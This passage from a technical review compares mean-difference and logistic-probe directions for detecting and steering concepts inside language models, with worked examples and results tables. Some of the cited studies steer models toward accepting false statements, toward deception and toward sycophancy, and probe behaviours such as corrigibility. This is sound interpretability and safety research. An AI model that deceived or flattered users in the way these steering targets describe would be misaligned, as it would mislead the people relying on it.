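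In simulations with 64 sensors and 1,000 measurements per dataset, the raw weights of three versions of logistic regression had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern. Multiplying the weights by the covariance raised the correlations to 0.96 or higher.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same difference between the two directions in image-recognition networks. In one test they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions and recorded how this changed the activations. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network and three sets of images, the mean difference matched the change better than a classifier's weights did, although the classifier was better at separating images with the added feature from those without it. The mean difference was almost bound to match better, because it estimates something close to the average change from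 adding a feature. The result confirms that the classifier points away from the mean difference, but it doesn't show which direction has more effect on the network's output.

A pattern can also mislead. Haufe and colleagues warn that a brain recording may contain a weak signal that closely tracks the mental state and a much larger artefact that is only slightly correlated with it. The artefact can then dominate the pattern. The loud number in the example above could be such an artefact if, for instance, it tracked sentence length and the acceptable sentences happened to be a little longer. The mean difference would then point almost entirely along sentence length, and a steering experiment would mostly test how length affects the verdict.

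### Between the two directions

The classifier and the mean difference are the two ends of one continuous family:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix and λ ≥ 0. Adding λI treats every direction as if its variance were larger by λ. At λ = 0, w_λ is the best classifier. When λ is much larger than all the variances in Σ, they have little effect and w_λ points nearly along Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker built this family of directions for real language models to measure which values of λ work best for detection and which for steering.

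In the two-number example, each weight is the gap divided by the variance plus λ:

| λ | Cosine with Δμ | AUROC | Unit push moves the loud number by | Unit push moves the quiet number by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best classifier) | 0.05 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| very large (mean difference) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

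Even a λ of 0.01 is 25 times the quiet number's variance but negligible compared with the loud number's variance of 4. It therefore cuts the quiet number's weight from 250 to about 10 and leaves the loud number's weight at 0.5.

Many researchers move along this family unintentionally, because they usually add a penalty on large weights to keep a classifier from overfitting. Haufe and colleagues show that, for a least-squares classifier, the usual penalty gives weights of exactly this form, with a stronger penalty acting as a larger λ. A heavily penalised probe therefore points closer to the mean difference than an unpenalised one would. This may be one reason why some moral probes, such as Reblitz-Richardson's, lie at about 45 degrees to the mean difference rather than nearly 90.

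### What if later layers read the quiet number?

The example has so far assumed that the language model uses the loud number, but the geometry doesn't require this. Haufe and colleagues make a related point about brains. A pattern describes how recordings change with a mental state, but an experimenter who controls brain activity directly and observes behaviour needs a model of the behaviour instead. Steering is the same kind of experiment, since it changes a language model's activations directly and observes the output.

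For a small push, calculus gives the answer. Let g be the gradient of the verdict z with respect to the activation, the list of how fast z changes as each number in the activation changes. A push of length ε along a unit vector v changes the verdict by approximately

ε·(g·v)

This expression doesn't include the labels or the covariance. The most effective direction for a push of a given length is g, which depends only on what the later layers compute. If those layers use only the loud number, g = (1, 0), and pushing along the mean difference has an effect of 0.999, compared with 0.002 for the classifier direction. If they use only the quiet number, g = (0, 1), and the classifier direction has an effect of 1.00, compared with 0.05 for the mean difference.

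The result also depends on the length of each push. With pushes of equal length, pushing along the classifier changes the verdict more than pushing along the difference between the averages if the verdict is at least about 5% more sensitive to a unit change in the quiet number than to one in the loud number. Even then, the quiet number would account for only about 5% of the ordinary difference in verdicts between the classes, because it normally differs so little between them. A push of length one along the classifier moves the quiet number by 50 of its standard deviations, to values that no real text produces, where the small-push formula might not apply.

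Marks and Tegmark's scaling avoids this by setting the length of each push according to its own probe's score. The mean difference keeps its full length of 2.0 units, while the classifier push shrinks in proportion to the cosine between the two directions, here to 0.104 units. The verdict would have to be more than 500 times as sensitive to the quiet number before the classifier push had the larger effect. So a researcher can change which direction has the larger effect by changing only the scale.

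If the verdict is a linear function of the activation, z = g·h + c, the average verdict on acceptable acts exceeds that on unacceptable acts by g·Δμ. The advantage of the mean difference, Δμ, is that adding it to an activation raises the verdict by exactly this amount, whichever numbers the later layers use. Fel and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that a network ignores a concept only if g·Δμ = 0, and that a lack of response to the classifier direction doesn't prove the network ignores the concept. The classifier direction can even push the verdict the wrong way. In Haufe and colleagues' example with the filter (1, 2), suppose a later layer computes the first number minus the second. Adding the mean difference raises that layer's output by 3, but a unit push along the filter lowers it by 0.45.

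Real networks are not linear, and a full push may be large enough for the nonlinearity to affect the result. The later layers can also get information about the act from other positions in the text, which a push at one token doesn't change.

There is also reason to expect later layers to resemble a good classifier, because their input contains the same noise as the probe's. A layer that used only the loud number would have an AUROC of 0.76, meaning it would misrank about one in four pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable act. Suppose instead that the model ranks 99% of these pairs correctly, and that its verdict depends linearly on these two numbers alone. Then the verdict must be at least 55 times as sensitive to the quiet number as to the loud one, and a push along the classifier's direction changes it about 15 times as much as an equally long push along the difference between the averages.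 The argument that probes fail because they rely on quiet numbers is therefore weakest for the moral distinctions a model makes most reliably, unless the model uses information elsewhere to make them.

Evidence about what networks read is mixed. Fel and colleagues trained small readouts on an image model's activations to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. A penalty discouraged each readout from relying on a chosen background direction. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was above 94% when that direction was the mean difference, but only 61 to 63% when it was the discriminant direction, apparently because the readouts still relied on high-variance background activations that the penalty hardly affected. But the researchers trained these readouts from scratch on photographs where relying on the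 background did not hurt accuracy, whereas a language model's later layers are trained together with the activations they read.

Sadeghi and Becker tested language models more directly, for truthfulness and sentiment. They assumed that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the output, and used this to predict how strongly each of 14 directions in the λ family would steer at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text. In each of the six combinations of three models and two concepts, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, but the sizes didn't always match. For sentiment, one intermediate direction was predicted to steer 1.12 times as strongly as the mean difference in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.19 times in Qwen3.5 9B, but the measured figures were 1.29 and 1.51. For truthfulness, a direction near the classifier end had 0.64 times the effect of the mean difference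 in Gemma 3 12B, against a predicted 0.33, and 0.21 times in Llama, against a predicted 0.38. The later layers evidently also respond to something at right angles to the mean difference, which strengthens a push along the classifier in some models and weakens it in others.

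## Can the way a probe is fitted make its direction useless for steering?

Probes learn from a few dozen to a few thousand examples, and in a sample of that size almost every direction correlates slightly with the labels by chance. A classifier can therefore give a large weight to a direction along which activations vary little, even if the two classes don't really differ along it, which wouldn't happen with unlimited data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that these chance correlations can make up most of a probe's direction if nothing discourages large weights. The paper's probes predict numbers such as birth years, not moral labels.

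### A chance correlation in a quiet direction

Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error of its predictions. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. To compare them, Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated across the dataset. The error then splits into a separate problem for each component. Write z_j for the coordinate of example j along one component and f_j for the number to predict, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w on that component minimises

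Σ (w·z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ z_j f_j / (Σ z_j² + λ) = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, var is its variance and n is the number of examples.

A component unrelated to the target still covaries with it in any sample, typically by about σ_z·σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the formula divides this covariance by σ_z², so the weight is about σ_f/(σ_z·√n) and grows without limit as σ_z shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor cannot fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero as σ_z does.

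Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The model uses a component with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Another component has a variance of 0.0001 and no real connection to the target.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
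| Quiet and unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.00011 (chance) | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the unrelated component gets more than four times the weight of the one the model uses. The weights of 1,000 such components would form a vector of length 35, and the cosine between the probe direction and the component the model uses would be 0.007. With the penalty, the cosine would be above 0.999.

### Two networks with known correct answers

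To test this, Emneby and colleagues needed tasks where they knew the correct output after an intervention. The first task uses a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per activation, which other researchers had trained to predict a simple random process. The process moves between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities, called the belief state, contain everything that helps to predict the next symbol. Emneby's team fitted probes for the belief state on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. To steer, they made the smallest change to the activation that shifted the probe's output to a chosen belief state. They then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones for that belief state.

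The second task uses Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. Given a name and the words "was born in 19", the model assigns a probability to each possible next digit, and these probabilities give an expected decade. The probes predict the true birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name, a vector of 4,096 numbers. To test a direction, the researchers ran interchanges, replacing one person's component along that direction with another's. They then measured how far the model's expected decade was from the second person's actual birth decade.

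They also used Distributed Alignment Search to find the direction that works best in such interchanges. The method starts from a random direction, performs interchanges between many pairs of inputs, and compares each answer with the correct answer for the second input. Gradient descent then rotates the direction to reduce the error. The search optimises only the results of interventions, so the direction it finds may predict the birth year poorly.

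The table gives mean squared errors. In the small transformer, each method finds a plane because the three probabilities sum to one. The angle is the larger of the two angles between the planes.

| Network | Direction | Reading error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to searched direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
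| Small transformer | Ridge probe (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Searched | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe (λ = 10,000) | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Searched | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe gave the most accurate predictions but was the worst for steering. On Llama, its intervention error was the same as with no intervention. The searched direction gave the least accurate predictions on Llama. The researchers had scaled the birth years to a variance of 1, so its prediction error of 0.69 means that it accounts for only 31% of their variation.

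The ridge probe steered only partially. Its error of 7.1 is a typical miss of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without any intervention and 2.5 for the searched direction. Some of the remaining error may come from people whose birth years Llama doesn't know. The researchers also chose the λ with the lowest intervention error from about a dozen values, and they measured that error on the same data. But they fitted each candidate only to predict birth years, and picking the best of a dozen is unlikely to explain on its own why the ridge probe lies just 26 degrees from the searched direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

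An interchange moves the activation much less along the unpenalised direction than along the ridge direction, because the component typically differs between two random people by 0.2 units along the first and 2.8 along the second. The result therefore shows that ordinary variation along the unpenalised direction has almost no effect on the answer, but it doesn't show what a larger push would do. The researchers also looked for a combination of the probe's components that might matter even if none did alone. They searched only the 100 components with the largest weights, which held 35% of the probe's total squared weight, and found no direction that moved the answer.

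### When held-out accuracy misses the problem

Testing a probe on new examples is the usual way to catch chance correlations, and it worked on Llama. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28.

In the small transformer, the same test would have favoured the wrong probe. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe had an error of 0.0004, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Held-out accuracy only exposes correlations that disappear in new data, and the correlations this probe relied on persisted. Emneby and colleagues don't explain where those correlations come from. With the full set of sequences, more than 90% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight was on a single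 component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, so small that it may be little more than rounding error. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a probe can generalise well from quantities that have no practical effect on the network's output.

Too much penalty also made steering worse in both networks. On Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the searched direction as λ grew, then away again. As λ becomes very large, the variance in the divisor becomes negligible and each weight becomes proportional to the covariance alone. For a two-class probe, this gives the mean-difference direction.

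The formula suggests why this could hurt. Chance covariance is proportional to a component's standard deviation, so it is largest in the components with the most variance. Llama's highest-variance component had a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 examples, its typical chance covariance with the target would be 1.8, nearly twice the real covariance of the useful component in the example above. At λ = 10,000, the large variance in the divisor keeps this component's weight negligible, but with a large enough penalty its weight would exceed the useful component's. A moderate penalty therefore reduces the effect of chance correlations in low-variance directions without giving much weight to those in high-variance ones. The small transformer needs a different explanation, because its ridge plane did not turn away from the searched plane. A heavier penalty shrinks the probe's weights, so a longer push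 is needed to change its reading by the same amount, and the researchers may have pushed too far.

### Logistic probes trained on a few dozen texts

Unlike these, moral probes are usually logistic, and Emneby and colleagues say that their theory covers only regression on continuous targets. Moral probes also tend to have fewer examples than dimensions, whereas the Llama probes had about twice as many examples as dimensions. Each moral foundation probe in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* has 2,049 parameters and 64 training texts. A linear probe of that size can separate almost any 64 texts perfectly, even if their labels are random.

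If a logistic regression probe's weights classify every training text correctly, doubling them makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so no set of weights is best. The direction then depends on how the researcher trains the probe and when training stops.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction ordinary gradient descent approaches. After t steps the weights are roughly

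w(t) ≈ ŵ·log t

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the closest texts. The reason is that a correctly classified text affects the next step in proportion to about e^(−s), where s is its score in favour of the correct label. If two texts have scores of 5 and 10, the closer one has about 150 times as much influence. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the closest texts matter.

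A penalty that shrinks towards zero leads to the same maximum-margin direction, but a fixed penalty generally doesn't. Gradient descent approaches that direction very slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so the distance left after 1,000 steps takes until about step 1,000,000 to halve.

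Training starts somewhere more familiar. With all weights at zero and equally many texts in each class, every prediction is ½, and the first step of gradient descent is proportional to

(1/n) Σ (y_i − ½) h_i = ¼(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is exactly the mean-difference direction. A very heavy penalty has the same effect as stopping here, because it keeps the weights close to zero. On separable data, a logistic probe fitted to raw activations therefore lies on a path from the mean difference to the maximum-margin direction. The penalty and the length of training determine its position on that path.

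The moral foundation probes are harder to interpret, because Reblitz-Richardson trained them for 50 passes through the data with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes the direction that training approaches. Its first step changes every weight by the same amount, however large the gap between the averages is in that dimension. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, this step would have a cosine of about 0.8 with the mean difference. The cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 in Reblitz-Richardson's paper could therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the way the model represents morality.

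Reblitz-Richardson checked how much the directions depend on the particular texts by resampling the 32 training pairs 200 times and retraining on each resample. The new directions had average cosines with the originals of 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers and mostly above 0.80 in later layers. The directions would probably change more with entirely new pairs, since each resample contains about 63% of the original ones.

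### Why standardising can undo the penalty

The maximum-margin direction need not put large weights on numbers that barely vary, because they can't widen the gap much. This changes if the researcher first standardises the activations by dividing each number by its standard deviation. Every number then has a variance of 1 in the regression formula. If the numbers are uncorrelated, the divisor is 1 + λ/n for all of them, so the penalty shrinks every weight equally and leaves the direction unchanged. Converting back to raw units then enlarges the weights on the numbers that barely vary. Real activations are correlated, so a penalty still has some effect on the direction.

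A logistic probe can have the same problem, as an example with four texts shows. Suppose two texts describing acceptable acts have activations (1, 0.1) and (5, 0.1), and two describing unacceptable acts have activations (−1, −0.1) and (−5, −0.1). The mean difference is (6, 0.2), which lies almost entirely along the first coordinate. The table gives the probe direction in raw units, scaled so that the larger weight is 1.

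| Activations | Penalty | Probe direction | Angle to mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nearly zero | (1, 0.1) | 4° |
| Raw | Very heavy | (1, 0.03) | 0° |
| Standardised | Nearly zero | (0.008, 1) | 88° |
| Standardised | Very heavy | (0.02, 1) | 87° |

In this example, standardising turns the probe almost perpendicular to the mean difference, and even an unlimited penalty doesn't turn it back. Wu and Shi also fitted their whistleblower probe to standardised activations, and it lay at a similar angle to the mean difference.

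Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, standardise the probe's inputs to prevent a few large values from dominating the choice of penalty. Their method tries 100 penalties for a logistic probe and keeps the one with the best accuracy on validation data. It targets perfectly separable training data, which most moral probes have. In a check on six datasets at 28 layers each, 152 of the 168 training sets were perfectly separable. Compared with a fixed penalty, choosing the penalty this way raised test accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers and made the directions more stable. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data, the median cosine between the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty and 0.99 for the mean difference.

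Accuracy and stability don't show whether a direction affects the model's output, and neither does the paper's 100% steering success rate. A push counted as a success if it moved the probe's own output above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, and the researchers had calculated its length to do that. In one of their examples, after a push moved the probe's output towards "hate", the model wrote a sentence about diverse perspectives making society more inclusive. The researchers also had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly generated text expressed the intended sentiment. The average was 1.7 without steering, 2.9 with RAPTOR and 2.1 with a competing method that averages over several probe directions. The test didn't include the mean difference or a fixed penalty.

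Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared penalised logistic probes with mean differences in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They fitted probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a fixed penalty and standardised activations. The mean difference steered better for deception and high stakes, but the logistic probe steered better for sycophancy. So a penalty doesn't guarantee that a standardised probe will steer as well as the mean difference, but standardising doesn't always make the direction useless for steering.

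A probe fitted on a small dataset can still give a direction that works for steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes for honesty and compassion on only 50 scenarios each, using activations averaged over whole responses but not standardised. For both traits and at every layer, the probe direction was close to the mean difference. Steering along these directions largely restored honest and compassionate answers in models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive.

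The maximum-margin limit helps explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose the texts in each class differ from their class average by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. Every text then matters equally for the margin, and the maximum-margin direction is exactly the difference between the sample averages. The two directions can differ more when the texts are spread more unevenly.

Standardising may also partly explain why Wu and Shi's probe failed to steer while Yu and colleagues' probes succeeded. One could test this directly by fitting the same moral probe with and without standardising, at a range of penalties, and comparing how far each direction moves the verdict. Emneby and colleagues propose part of this as a next step, choosing a logistic probe's penalty by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy.

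## Does the mean difference always steer better?

The mean difference usually changes a model's answers more than the best classifier's direction does, but in a few tests a direction from logistic regression has matched or beaten it. A direction between the two often works better than the mean difference. Nearly all the direct comparisons concern truthfulness, sentiment or an assistant's behaviour rather than moral verdicts, and their results also depend on how large the researchers made each push.

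### Making a model accept false statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared the two directions in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They gave the model two statements marked TRUE or FALSE and a third to complete, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". To locate the information behind the model's answer, they copied activations one at a time from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They applied their pushes at the statement's last word and full stop, one of the places where copying changed the answer.

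They fitted the directions to statements about cities or about the sizes of numbers, then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A direction that only tracked something about cities would therefore fail. They measured the effect on false statements as

effect = (D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). An effect of 0 means that the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did real true ones. They used the mirror image of this formula for pushing true statements towards false.

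| Model | Statements used to fit the direction | False to true: logistic | False to true: mean difference | True to false: logistic | True to false: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 13B | Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 13B | "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 13B | "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
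| 70B | Cities | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 70B | Cities, with negations | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 70B | "x is larger than y" | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 70B | "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

In the 13B model, the mean difference had two to six times the effect of the logistic direction, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model the gap was mostly small, and the logistic direction did slightly better in two of the eight comparisons.

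The training statements also mattered. In the 13B model, adding "smaller" statements to the "larger" ones cut the mean difference's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements.

The two pushes also had different lengths. Marks and Tegmark's scaling by probe score makes the logistic push shorter, with a length proportional to the cosine between its direction and the mean difference. A weak effect from the logistic push could therefore mean that later layers don't use its direction, or only that the push was short.

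### How long should each push be?

Im and Li's theorem gives one reason for using exactly those lengths. Their criterion is the squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner, which splits into two parts:

E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² = E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − Δμ‖² + ‖Δμ − v‖²

The first part doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = Δμ, which proves the theorem. If v has to lie along some other unit direction u, the second part is smallest when v has length u·Δμ, which is the length Marks and Tegmark used. By this criterion, they gave the logistic direction its best length. But the criterion measures distances between activations, so a longer v might still change the answer more.

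In their own experiment, Im and Li steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction from people), refusal and wealth seeking. Each test question had two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. For every method, they set the length of the push by trying six multipliers from 0.5 to 3 and keeping the one that worked best on separate validation questions.

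The mean difference gave the target answer a higher average probability than the classifier vector did for all seven behaviours, by 6 to 27 percentage points. It also did better on all seven at steering in the opposite direction. Vector length may partly explain these results. Im and Li initially set the classifier vector's length to the standard deviation of the activations along it. On the corrigibility data, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, but the classifier vector was much shorter, and Im and Li link its weaker effect to that. A multiplier of at most 3 may not have made up the difference in length.

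The ranking was less consistent when the model wrote free-form answers. Im and Li compared GPT-4's ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, after adding each vector once and after subtracting it once. The classifier vector had a larger effect than the mean difference for three behaviours. For corrigibility, it changed the average rating by 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference.

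Giving both vectors the same length doesn't make a comparison fair either, because a model can be much more sensitive in some directions than in others, as the whistleblower study showed. A direction could also appear to steer well simply because it disturbs everything the model does.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker solved this by fixing how much each push may disturb unrelated text. They measured the disturbance on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, comparing the model's next-token probabilities without the push (p) and with it (p′):

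K = average of Σ p(t)·ln[p(t)/p′(t)], summed over all tokens t

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the push changes nothing. They tried each direction at six strengths and estimated its steering effect at a shared value of K. For a small push, K grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated between strengths using √K. The shared value was between 0.001 and 0.003, depending on the model and concept. For scale, shifting the probabilities of two possible next tokens from 50% each to 53% and 47% gives a K of about 0.002.

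They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B at a layer a little less than halfway through each network. They steered truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the difference between the log-probability of the true answer and that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

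The directions came from the family w_λ, which runs from the best classifier to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker used 13 values of λ, from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference. Here τ is the average within-class variance per dimension.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between λ = 10τ and λ = 316τ, much closer to the mean difference, though no direction clearly beat the mean difference itself. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

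For sentiment, by contrast, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect. An intermediate direction steered better than both. When the researchers chose it on one half of the test data and measured it on the other, its effect was 27 to 56% larger than the mean difference's.

The result changed little as the allowed disturbance varied from a quarter to four times the shared K. The best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in every combination. It was the mean difference itself only once, for truthfulness in Qwen at the highest K.

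### Does only the part along the mean difference count?

Sadeghi and Becker's predictions, which assume that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the answer, also show what the equal side effect does to the comparison. If a is the length of a push relative to the activation, the predicted effect is

effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) · cos(w_λ, Δμ)

Near the classifier end, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46. Pushes along these directions disturbed neutral text slightly less per unit of length, so at the same K the researchers could make them 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as pushes along the mean difference. The extra length made up for only a small part of the low cosine. At equal length, the classifier directions would have looked even weaker.

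In Gemma, the prediction was consistently too low. Sadeghi and Becker explain that Gemma's mean difference has a large component that neither separates the classes nor changes the answers. This component makes every other direction look less similar to the mean difference than it is in the parts that do separate the classes or change the answers. Another direction can also steer better than the mean difference by leaving out this component, which disturbs unrelated text.

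### Different texts, different winners

The sentiment result depended on a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and those used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, but steered the model on prompts with only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". They then repeated the experiment using the short prompts for both steps. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts. The table gives each direction's effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

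| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
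| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the detector-like direction became poor at steering sentiment in all three models, and an intermediate direction lost its advantage in two of them. The mean difference between long reviews is apparently not the best direction to add to a short prompt.

Gemma showed the opposite pattern on truthfulness. Without the instruction, the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ, which is nearly the best detector, steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference. Although the best steering direction was not the mean difference itself, it was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was, as in all the other combinations.

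The same pattern held across the ten layers tested in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than those that detected best. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where pushing along the mean difference slightly lowered the preference for true answers. Yet the mean difference was the best of the six directions tested, or within one standard error of the best, in only 8 of the 60 combinations. For truthfulness, the best direction often led by only a small margin. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by at least 10% in 29 of 30 combinations, though this test used the original, unmatched texts.

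The choice of layer affected steering much more than detection. In Llama, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.94 at layer 28. Between those layers, the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and neither direction would have looked useful for steering at layer 28.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried to make the models say "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts. In Llama, on questions where the model had been wrong and inconsistent, the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points, compared with 32 for the detector direction. The two directions were about equal in Qwen (30 and 28 points) and Gemma (18 points each).

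The researchers computed all these directions with a formula instead of training a logistic probe, which can give a different direction when there are few examples. They also equalised the disturbance only on neutral sentences, so one direction may still have disturbed the test questions more than another.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three directions: the mean difference between activations averaged over the relevant tokens, an ordinary logistic probe trained on the same tokens, and a logistic probe that also learned how much weight to give each token. They set each direction's length by probe score, as Marks and Tegmark did, so a coefficient of 1 covers the gap between the two class averages.

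To measure the effect, they pushed the activations of a transcript without the behaviour and asked the model whether the behaviour was present, for example with "Was the assistant in the dialogue above being deceptive?". They computed the effect with the same formula as Marks and Tegmark, using YES and NO in place of TRUE and FALSE. The table shows the results at a coefficient of 2.

| Behaviour and test texts | Mean difference | Ordinary logistic probe | Logistic probe with learned token weights |
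|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, texts like those used for fitting | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Deception, role-playing scenarios | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

On another set of deception scenarios, the ordinary logistic direction had the opposite of its intended effect. The effect fell steadily from +0.09 at a coefficient of −2 to −0.09 at +2, so pushing the model "towards deception" made it slightly less likely to report deception.

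For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the probe with learned token weights steered best, reaching 0.81 on familiar topics and 0.77 on arithmetic. The ordinary logistic direction stayed within 0.07 of zero, so the result doesn't show that logistic regression steers better in general. The learned weights probably helped because the replies follow a template and differ mainly in their last content word. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes that difference, while learned weights can emphasize that word. A mean difference taken at the last token detected sycophancy best on new topics, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with it.

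Which direction worked best also depended on how success was measured. Bajwa and Poesio had the model write its own replies under steering, and another language model rated them from 1 to 10 for sycophancy. At a coefficient of 1, the mean difference raised the average from about 1 to more than 9, while the logistic directions barely changed it. The replies steered with the mean difference also became much less coherent, with average ratings of 2.9 and 4.2 out of 10. At the same coefficient, the mean difference made the model less likely to report sycophancy in a transcript, with effects of −0.53 and −0.92.

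The choice of layers favoured the mean difference. The researchers steered with all three directions at the five layers where the mean difference had the largest effect. For high stakes and sycophancy, these were layers 6 to 10, well before the layers where detection worked best.

### When a logistic direction works as well or better

The mean difference and the logistic direction can be too similar for a useful comparison. Herbster and colleagues measured the cosine between them at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For compassion, the averages were 0.99 and 0.98, or angles of about 8 and 11 degrees. For honesty, they were 0.94 and 0.80. When a Llama model was instructed to be dismissive, steering along the logistic direction raised its compassion rating from 25 to 78 out of 100, close to the 81 it had with ordinary instructions. Steering along the mean difference would probably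 have had about the same effect.

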